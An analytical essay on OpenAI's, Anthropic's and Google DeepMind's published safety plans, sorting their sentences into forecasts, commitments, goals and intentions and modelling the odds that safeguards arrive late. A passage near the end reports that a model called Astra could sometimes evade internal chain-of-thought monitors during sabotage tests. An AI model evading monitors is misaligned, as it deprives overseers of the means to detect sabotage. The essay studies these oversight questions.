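# Forecasts and Commitments in AI Developers' Safety Plans

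## Two kinds of statement in a safety plan

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish plans for keeping those systems safe. The plans describe dangers that future models may bring, such as help with making biological weapons, and the measures the company intends to take against them. Because many of these models do not exist yet, much of the text is about the future, and it mixes forecasts with commitments. A forecast is a statement about what will happen or exist, such as that a certain misuse filter will be ready by the time models need it, and events can show it to be false. A company makes a commitment when it binds itself to do or not do something, such as to hold a model back until that filter is ready. It can then keep or break the commitment.

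### OpenAI's Superalignment announcement

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, and the announcement contained both kinds of statement a few lines apart. The team would work on how to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intent, a problem known as alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote that the company had no way to control such a system. The usual training methods rely on people to supervise a model, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was aligned, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on the rest of the problem.

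OpenAI aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It called this goal incredibly ambitious and "not guaranteed to succeed", but was optimistic that a focused, concerted effort could solve the problem. According to a footnote, success would involve evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved.

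OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

Reporters could judge the pledge within a year. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote on X that his team had at times struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded what remained of the team, about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that its research teams would now take on the work. A few days later, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), published in Fortune, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it had never received anything close to 20%. It drew instead on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed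 every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

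OpenAI has some defence in the wording of the pledge. The pledge ran over four years, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with the bulk of the compute in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure uses the same base as the pledge, the team received less than half of what even the 5% reading required. Under the back-loaded reading, though, OpenAI has until the fourth year ends in July 2027 to provide most of the compute. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem, not to the team by name, and expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could in principle count.

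This defence is weak. OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet, yet it turned down the team's requests and then dissolved the team. When Kahn asked, OpenAI offered no alternative calculation. The reporting is good evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge in substance, although the sources were anonymous and the wording left the company a little room to argue that it hadn't.

The four-year aim, by contrast, is not due until July 2027. The team's disappearance did not make it false, because OpenAI could still reach it through the groups that took over the work. Nobody could have marked the aim as missed in May 2024, however poor its prospects looked.

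OpenAI was optimistic about what a focused, concerted effort would achieve. If OpenAI withheld much of that effort, a miss in July 2027 will reveal little about whether the original estimate was sound, because the estimate assumed the full effort. A developer that breaks a commitment can therefore make its own forecast harder to test.

### What must fit what

A forecast should match what happens, whereas someone who makes a commitment should act to match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If alignment is still unsolved in July 2027, OpenAI's expectation will have been wrong. If OpenAI gave the problem 2% of its compute after pledging 20%, the fault was in what it did, not in the pledge.

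The remedies differ for the same reason. Someone who learns that a forecast was wrong should change it, but changing the words of a broken commitment does not repair the breach, although new words may be sensible for the future. For example, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in the public log for its safety policy in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months in the new version of the policy, arguing that teams in a hurry run worse tests. Six months may well be the better limit, but it applies to later rounds of testing, so the earlier round was still late.

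A developer can keep its commitments and still be wrong in its forecasts, or the reverse. OpenAI could have delivered all the compute it pledged and still found alignment as hard as before, contrary to its forecast. It could also have denied the team that compute and had its forecast come true by luck. A reader judging a developer's reliability therefore has to assess separately how accurate its forecasts are and whether it keeps its commitments.

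Some statements, including the Superalignment aim, fall between forecasts and commitments. A public goal is a published target that the developer says it will pursue and report on, without binding itself to reach it. The fullest set of these is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that Anthropic has kept since February 2026. One goal is to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attempted misuse of the company's products with little or no human involvement. Anthropic warns that the goals may change, and it undertakes to publish updates on whether it has met them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that Anthropic describes the goals as "no hard commitments" while accepting that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in the same policy revision that dropped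 an earlier commitment to pause.

A public goal can come with both a commitment and a forecast. Anthropic would not break a commitment by missing a target date, but it would if it stopped publishing updates on its targets. Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, and it forecasts that it will have accomplished most of its goals by then. That forecast could fail if the goals take longer than expected or the capability arrives early.

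The plans share some other terms. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the risk from a model. Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and security against theft of the model itself. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which a plan requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had become the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model. A safety framework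 is the published policy that contains such rules and sets out how a developer will assess and manage severe risks, usually by tying thresholds to safeguards.

### Which documents count as safety plans

Safety frameworks are the oldest and most common type. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted another 11 companies that had adopted something similar. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical ability. Under it, the company commits to building safeguards before it deploys a model that crosses a threshold.

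Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting its own in the summer of 2026 as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its policy first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

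Some companies now publish a second framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with new rules in California and the European Union, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and notes that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The legal document may therefore leave out some of the company's commitments.

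Roadmaps are newer. Anthropic keeps one, and Williams and Freund hoped other companies would follow. The public version omits some material, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time staff can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role in the company.

Alongside the Roadmap, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and which it has committed to publish every three to six months. They cover all the models it offers to the public and, where it judges the added risk to be significant, models it uses only internally. Most of a Risk Report concerns the present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues, for instance, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. But it also contains forecasts, because a claim that the expected harm from a known flaw is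 low is a claim about what will probably happen. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and such a change would make an accurate assessment out of date.

Essays by chief executives also belong on the list, though they have no fixed format. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company had already taken towards them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the most concrete step, which was that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's formal policy allowed but did not require a pause, so a reader who followed only the policy would have missed the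 decision. Amodei also wrote, in brackets, that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He did not explain who would make that judgement or on what evidence, and it is hard to tell whether he was committing the company or predicting what it would do.

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal is that AI companies would agree on the limits together and would need to have safeguards ready before each step up. A company that makes a proposal of this sort is asking other companies to make a commitment, but the proposal is not by itself a commitment.

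A document counts as a safety plan if the developer uses it to tell the public how it expects, or commits, to keep its models safe. Announcements such as the one for Superalignment therefore count too, whatever the company calls them.

### Two questions for an outside reader

Commitments can be harder for outsiders to check than forecasts, even when they concern the developer's own conduct and include numbers. In the Superalignment case, OpenAI could have compared its compute records with the 20% figure at any time, but the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to a reporter, some of them afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The four-year aim was much vaguer, but by OpenAI's own definition success depends on convincing other researchers, so people outside the company will be able to see whether it has succeeded. One case doesn't show that commitments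 are generally harder to check, and much depends on how a developer words them and what records it publishes.

What does a developer owe the public if it keeps its commitments but its forecast fails? Suppose OpenAI had delivered every chip it pledged but had not solved the problem by July 2027. The company could fairly reply that it never guaranteed success. But it had published its optimism and used the announcement to recruit researchers. In its footnote, it said only that it hoped its findings would help it and the wider community plan if it lacked very high confidence in its solutions. OpenAI might owe the public an explanation and a new estimate, a change in how fast it builds more capable models, or nothing.

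## Sorting a plan's sentences

Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its safety plan has to decide which of its sentences are forecasts and which are commitments. The verb doesn't reliably show the difference. "Will" often marks a commitment, but in October 2024 Anthropic published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of future safeguards and wrote many of them with "will". In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds "will be deemed" to pose an acceptable risk. That sentence sets a rule for how the company classifies the model, so it is neither a forecast nor a commitment.

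"Expect" can also express either a forecast or an instruction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses it to forecast that AI models will soon do most of the company's security work. The paper also uses it to instruct staff, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the company's monitoring system is false.

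Four questions work better than the verb:

1. Does the truth of the sentence depend on the speaker's choice or on the world?
2. What event would count against it?
3. Would that event be a mistake or a breach?
4. What would a reasonable reader take the sentence to promise?

### Choice, events and blame

Many sentences in a safety plan describe outcomes that depend partly on the developer and partly on the world, and a careful plan separates the two. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) does so for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic undertakes to keep its protections at least as robust as they are now, which is a commitment because Anthropic controls the strength of its own filters. It also expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but this is a forecast because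 attackers also affect whether the filters work. Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

Other sentences combine a forecast with a commitment. In the same policy, Anthropic wrote that it would develop its internal red-teaming (attacks by its own staff and systems on its safeguards) until it found more weaknesses than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic could decide to fund that work but couldn't guarantee the result. The work did succeed. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. If the work had failed despite a serious effort, a reader would have needed to know whether Anthropic had committed to the effort or to the result.

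To find the event that would count against a sentence, it helps to write a one-line news report of the failure. For Anthropic's statement that it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, the line would be "Six months have passed and Anthropic has published no report." OpenAI closed its September announcement about Astra with "We will take the time and do the work needed to meet that responsibility," and nobody could write such a line for that sentence.

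Some sentences fall between these extremes because they can be shown to be false, but only by a standard that the developer applies itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. An internal advisory group assesses whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair regarding the quality of the safeguards, but OpenAI has still committed to making the assessment and would break its word if it deployed such a model without one.

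Some sentences name two acceptable outcomes. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that by 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposed policy framework on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against proposing one. It would break this commitment only by publishing neither. The commitment is easy to keep, but it is clear, and it obliges Anthropic to give the public an answer.

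A reader can tell a mistake from a breach by its direction of fit, a distinction the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the fault is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the fault is in the record. When events don't match a safety plan, a reader can likewise ask whether the developer should have acted differently or written something different. It would be a breach if Anthropic let seven months pass between Risk Reports, but a mistaken forecast if people still did most of OpenAI's security work in 2030.

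### What the two classes leave out

Some sentences in a plan, such as public goals, are neither forecasts nor commitments. Anthropic's Roadmap lists security improvements and says that the company "will aim to achieve a strong majority of them" by 1 July 2027. If Anthropic achieved only a third, it would not have breached a commitment, and the shortfall alone would not show that it had made a bad forecast.

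An if-then commitment binds a developer to act once a stated condition holds. The required action can be quite modest. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company "will assess the proximity of the model" to the dangerous level and analyse the risk. This commits Google DeepMind to an investigation and a response plan, but not to a pause. The original idea was more demanding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies in 2023, recalls hoping that a rule against having certain capabilities without certain safeguards would push companies to build the safeguards quickly.

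Safety plans also contain recommendations to other developers, which can look like commitments. Anthropic's policy has a column of measures that it says every leading developer should take, and the company explains that it can't commit to taking them if others don't. Anthropic wouldn't break a commitment by skipping these measures, although a critic could fairly call it inconsistent for ignoring its own advice.

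Comparing the recommendations with what Anthropic expects of itself is still informative. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommended standard for basic chemical and biological weapons, and for AI systems that might sabotage the company's work. It does not say this for novel weapons, where the standard would probably call for security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the policy's version 3.0, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that Anthropic presumably does not expect to meet a standard unless it says so. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, since Anthropic may simply have drafted the rows differently.

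The remaining sentences are too vague for evidence to count against them. Google DeepMind, for example, writes that it strives to learn from monitoring its models after release, and it is hard to imagine evidence that it did not strive. But some sentences that use "strive" can be tested. Anthropic says it will strive not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. If it cut a goal and gave difficulty as the only reason, that would count against the sentence. In practice a company can nearly always find a second reason, so the commitment is weak, but outsiders can still use it to ask why a goal was cut.

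OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says, "We will continue to use and evolve the PF [Preparedness Framework]". This statement is nearly as safe for OpenAI to make. OpenAI would break it by dropping the Preparedness Framework altogether, but almost any revision would satisfy it, including one that removed half the safeguards.

### Intention, prediction and promise

The hard sentences to sort are those about the speaker's own future conduct, such as "We will publish by October". Publishing is up to the company, but if nothing has appeared by November, readers can't yet tell whether the company broke its word, changed its mind or misjudged how long the work would take.

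The philosopher J. L. Austin discussed this problem in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the book that made speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as promising or warning) a subject of study. Someone says "I shall be there", and a friend asks whether that is a promise. The speaker might answer that it is, that it isn't but they do intend to come, or that it isn't but, knowing their own weaknesses, they predict that they probably will. The original words fit a promise, an intention and a prediction equally well.

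A change in Anthropic's Roadmap shows why it matters whether a sentence in a plan is a prediction, a promise or an intention. The company had set a target of 15 May 2026 for the first phase of two ambitious security research projects. Ten days before that date, it moved the target to 30 September because it had decided to put the resources into a broader security effort that it thought would do more good. If the original date was a prediction, it was wrong by more than four months. If it was a promise, Anthropic was breaking it, because only the person who receives a promise can release the maker, and nobody outside the company had done so. If it was an intention, Anthropic revised it for a sensible reason and said so in advance. The date is best read as an intention, because Anthropic had described its Roadmap targets as goals that might change. In October the company reported that it had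 broadly achieved the substance of the first phase, although it had put little work into the physical security controls.

John Searle, who developed Austin's ideas, set out conditions for a promise in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker must be talking about their own future act. The listener must prefer that the speaker do it, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. A sincere speaker also intends to do it. A statement of intention can meet all of these conditions, but it doesn't meet the most important one, which is that the speaker must intend the words to place them under an obligation.

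Austin listed "intend" and "plan" among the same verbs as "promise", although he noted that announcing an intention is not promising. Searle later removed "intend" from the list. His narrower list is better for reading safety plans. When OpenAI writes that it plans to share more of its alignment research "in the near future", it states an intention without binding itself to it. A reader who treated every "plan" as a promise would find many breaches, and developers would soon stop describing their plans.

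When the wording of a sentence doesn't show whether it states a forecast or an intention, the developer's reasons may help. Anscombe imagined someone who says "I am going to fail in this exam" and is told by a friend that they surely aren't that bad at the subject. The speaker can then explain that they intend to fail and weren't estimating their chances. People support an estimate with evidence that the thing will happen, and an intention with reasons for doing it. When Anthropic moved its research target, it mainly gave reasons for doing other work first, which fits an intention. If it had cited how long similar projects usually take, the new date would have looked more like a forecast.

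In "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that people can become certain of their own future actions either from evidence, as an observer would, or by deciding. Someone who predicts their own action from evidence alone is treating it as something that will happen to them, like a sneeze. With voluntary actions, people usually come to know what they will do by deciding.

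One sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is hard to classify as a forecast or a commitment. In April 2025, when none of its models had reached the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The sentence is worded as a forecast, but only OpenAI could update the document.

The update seems not to have come in time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, using the two-part definition from the 2025 text, and it released the model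 two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Unless OpenAI published a new version in the last two weeks of August, what it expected did not happen, and even a version from those weeks would have come after the tests that first raised the concern.

OpenAI's sentence is best read as an intention worded as a forecast. OpenAI broke no promise, but it did not do what it had told readers to expect. Poor foresight explains only part of that, because even if Astra improved faster than OpenAI had foreseen, the company had sixteen months in which it could have revised the document at any time, and it had a good deal of control over how fast its models improved. The omission mattered because the 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and an update was the obvious place to specify them.

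On a common view, a sincere promise requires believing that you will keep it, and beliefs should follow the evidence. A developer that missed half its past deadlines could then not honestly promise to meet the next one. Berislav Marušić disagrees in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), where he considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, although many who try it fail. He argues that if the action is up to them, they may settle whether they will do it by deciding, based on their reasons for doing it, and that treating their own action only as a matter of statistics would evade the decision.

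Marušić's argument works for a publication date, because a company that really decides to be punctual can start earlier or move staff to make sure it is. It works less well for a result that depends on research, because a company can't make an unsolved problem easy by deciding to solve it. The argument also applies less well to a company than to a person, because the people who write "we will" may not control the budgets needed to do it. Anthropic says that many of its Roadmap goals need people across many departments to coordinate, and that it publishes the goals partly to bring about that coordination.

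Even where Marušić is right about the speaker, the reader of a safety plan should judge from the company's record whether it will publish on time, because the reader doesn't decide whether it does. A company can sincerely promise a report by October while a well-informed observer puts the chance at 60%, so a low forecast from outside does not turn the promise into a prediction.

### The doctors' assurances

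Courts have had to decide what a reasonable listener would think a confident speaker had promised. Two American cases about surgeons are especially useful because surgeons, like AI developers, know much more than their audience and often speak hopefully about results they do not fully control.

The Supreme Court of New Hampshire decided *Hawkins v. McGee* in 1929. Dr McGee had replaced a burn scar on George Hawkins's palm with skin from the young man's chest, and the operation went badly. Hawkins's father had asked beforehand how long his son would be in hospital. McGee said three or four days, and that the boy would be back at work with a good hand a few days after going home. The court held that this was only an opinion about how the treatment would probably go, so McGee was not liable merely because it took longer.

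According to Hawkins's evidence, McGee had also guaranteed to make the hand a "hundred per cent perfect hand". McGee replied that no reasonable person would take such words as a contract, but the court thought that a jury could. It relied partly on evidence that McGee had repeatedly asked the father for the chance to operate, and on the suggestion that he wanted to experiment with skin grafting, in which he had little experience. Listeners have more reason to take strong words seriously when the speaker uses them to win consent for something he wants.

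In *Sullivan v. O'Connor* (1973), the highest court in Massachusetts heard the case of a professional entertainer whose surgeon had promised to improve the look of her nose in two operations. He performed three and left it worse. The jury found that he had not been negligent but had broken his contract, and the court upheld the verdict. Justice Kaplan noted that doctors can seldom promise specific results in good faith, because medicine is uncertain and patients differ. Hopeful remarks may do a patient good, and a disappointed patient may later remember them as firm promises. But if courts never enforced such promises, charlatans could say whatever they liked. Kaplan therefore allowed the claims but required clear proof that the doctor had made a promise.

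Most readers of a developer's safety plan have no contract with the developer, so these cases don't show how a court would treat a plan, but they do suggest how to read one. Kaplan's caution applies to results that the speaker can't guarantee, such as a filter that no attacker will ever get past. Readers should be slow to treat a statement about such a result as a promise, especially if the company has added that it can't make guarantees. The caution applies much less to statements about the developer's own conduct. A surgeon may be unable to promise a perfect nose but can promise to show up for the operation, and a company can promise to publish a report.

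Like McGee in his eagerness to operate, a developer that cites its plan to recruit staff or persuade lawmakers invites them to take the plan's words at face value. So does a developer that gives its plan a strong label. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerously capable models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 has "our voluntary framework" in the same place, so a reasonable reader was entitled to expect more from the older document.

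Reasonable readers also have to take account of exceptions elsewhere in a document, because a commitment quoted without its exceptions sounds stronger than the one the company made. For example, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind reserves the right to change its whole approach as it learns more.

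Mowshowitz goes further and calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. He has a point, since people ordinarily cannot cancel a promise on their own. But Anthropic's board has to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company commits to publishing the new version no later than the day it takes effect. Until then, Anthropic can still break the old version, so its promises are real, but they offer little assurance about what the policy will require in two years.

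### Eleven sentences sorted

The table applies the questions to sentences from the three companies' documents. Anthropic's sentences are from version 3.4 of its policy unless marked as from the Roadmap.

| Sentence | What would count against it | What that would be | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | Six months without a report | Breach | Commitment |
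| Anthropic, on basic chemical and biological weapons: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" | Attackers defeat the safeguards often enough that no strong argument for safety remains | Mistake | Forecast |
| Anthropic: "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models are safe in stated ways | Nothing that Anthropic does or fails to do | Neither | Recommendation to others |
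| Anthropic, Roadmap: "we will aim to achieve a strong majority of them" | Too few of the security improvements by 1 July 2027 | Shortfall | Public goal |
| OpenAI, on Critical models: "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Development continues without them | Breach | If-then commitment |
| OpenAI: "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model is Critical | A model gets there first | Failure to carry out an intention, partly excused by poor foresight | Intention worded as a forecast |
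| OpenAI: "We expect models to soon drive most security work" | People still do most of it, at some date the reader has to choose | Mistake | Forecast without a date |
| OpenAI: "We aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes" | Slower alerts | Shortfall | Target; a public goal only if OpenAI reports the times |
| OpenAI: "We plan to share substantially more about our alignment research" | A long silence | Change of plan | Intention |
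| Google DeepMind, after an alert: "we will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" (its critical capability level) | No assessment | Breach | If-then commitment |
| Google DeepMind: "we strive to learn from our post-market monitoring mechanisms" | Hardly anything | Neither | Too vague to fail |

Two of these judgements are open to argument. A reasonable reader would take OpenAI's instruction to halt development as binding, although it appears in a column headed "guidelines", because OpenAI states elsewhere in the framework that it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. The 30-minute target is harder to classify. OpenAI published it but did not commit to reporting how often it meets it, so outsiders have no way of noticing a shortfall.

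### "We will" in Anthropic's company plan

Some sentences are hard to classify even with these questions. In version 3.4, Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has a column headed "our plan as a company". For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, the column begins with "We will" and lists five items. They include completing ambitious security research projects, testing alignment systematically, and the internal red-teaming that Anthropic has since completed. Another is achieving an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for signs of trouble.

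A footnote describes the column as a summary of "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". But all four items correspond to Roadmap goals, which the policy's introduction describes as "not hard commitments". The introduction also describes Anthropic's plans as things that "we expect to achieve" whatever other companies do. The policy therefore gives readers grounds for calling the same items commitments, public goals or forecasts.

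The items can be read as public goals only. The footnote also says that the column is an overview and contains no separate or additional plans, so an item should have the same force in the table as in the Roadmap. The Roadmap also words the monitoring goal more weakly than the policy does. Its heading is "Moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, where the policy has "Achieve".

On the other reading, only the dates are goals. Anthropic can finish its monitoring system later than the target of 1 January 2027, but it has committed to having the system in place once its models reach the threshold. This reading better explains the words "We will" and "commitments", as well as a table that matches each threshold with the measures required.

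The choice between the two readings could soon matter, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly have this ability as early as the beginning of 2027. If they do and the monitoring is unfinished, Anthropic must publicly report a missed goal on the first reading, and has broken a commitment on the second. The same question already applies to the alignment item, because in October 2026 Anthropic retired the matching Roadmap goal in its current form while it considered which goals would work best. Anthropic may have dropped the item if it was only a goal, but must still run the tests if it was a commitment. It was still running such tests and publishing the results when it retired the goal, so it had not fallen short on either reading.

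The fifth item has a different problem. In it, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on all this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert party. But under the section on external review, reaching this threshold makes review compulsory only if Anthropic has also removed so much from the public report that readers can't properly judge it, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust has asked for a review. Here the footnote does settle the conflict, because the column is only a summary and the narrower rule therefore applies.

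For the four Roadmap items, the public-goal reading is slightly stronger, because Anthropic's statement about Roadmap goals is specific, while its footnote covers a whole table. Someone who had read only the table would reasonably conclude that the items are commitments. Mowshowitz found the same confusion in version 3.0 and wrote, "We need new words for things." Anthropic could clear it up more simply by marking each item in the column as a goal or a commitment. Until it does, an outside reader should record these items as public goals whose status is in dispute and, before the threshold is reached, ask the company which reading it accepts.

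## Forecasts inside if-then commitments

An if-then commitment usually depends on an unstated forecast. Suppose a developer writes that if one of its models becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, strong misuse filters will be in place. The developer decides how many people work on the filters and whether to release the model, but it has much less control over when the filters will be good enough or when a model will acquire the ability. Its commitment to have the filters in place therefore depends on a forecast that they will be ready before a model acquires the ability. This is a relied-on forecast, meaning one that must be true for another part of the plan to work.

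If the filters are late, a developer that has also accepted a duty to stop must hold the model back until they are ready, so a six-month delay means the company loses six months. Without that duty, the developer may carry on with the model even though the forecast failed, and other people bear the extra risk until the filters are ready.

Current policies contain both versions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general duty to pause. It now must delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic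 risk. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies if several companies reach the threshold within months of each other and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers a very similar situation likely enough to prepare for. If a safeguard were late, Anthropic would still have to discuss the risk in a Risk Report. If it justified going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models made the danger unavoidable, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report, and development would continue if they did.

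### The odds of a late safeguard

A developer can expect its safeguard to be ready before a dangerous capability arrives and still run a large risk of being late. Suppose the capability will arrive in 18 months on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6 months, and the safeguard will take 15 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months. Assume both dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent.

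The average lead is three months, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 months. The safeguard is late if the lead is less than zero. Zero is only 0.3 standard deviations below the average, so the safeguard has a 38% chance of being late. If it is, a developer with a duty to stop would have to pause for seven months on average.

To cut the risk to 10%, the developer needs an average lead of 1.28 standard deviations, or about 13 months. If it still expected the capability in 18 months, it would have to plan to finish the safeguard in five. Even if it knew exactly when the safeguard would be ready, it would need a lead of nearly eight months, because it would still be unsure when the capability would arrive.

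Most thresholds also require more than one safeguard. If a plan needs two, each with the dates above and developed separately, the chance that at least one is late rises to 56%. The bell curve may also understate the risk of delay, since research projects tend to overrun by more than they finish early.

The two dates probably aren't independent. If their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the lead is √(100 − 96ρ) months, which gives these results:

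| Correlation between the dates | Chance that the safeguard is late, with a 3-month average lead | Average lead needed for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% | 15.6 months |
| 0 | 38% | 12.8 months |
| 0.5 | 34% | 9.2 months |
| 0.8 | 27% | 6.2 months |

Correlation makes only a modest difference to a plan with a three-month lead, but it greatly changes the lead that a cautious developer needs.

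The dates when a capability and its safeguard arrive could move together because AI does a growing share of safety work. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, so a surprise jump in ability might also bring its safeguards forward. But safeguards and new models compete for engineers and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company that moves people from safeguards to a new model brings the capability closer and delays the safeguard, which makes the correlation between the two dates negative.

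A more capable model can also weaken a safeguard that already works. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. The calculation assumes that a finished safeguard will keep working, but monitoring that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next.

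### Noticing the capability in time

The calculation also assumes that the developer will notice the capability on the day it arrives. This is a second forecast, implicit in the "if" half of the commitment, and Anthropic's record shows how it can fail.

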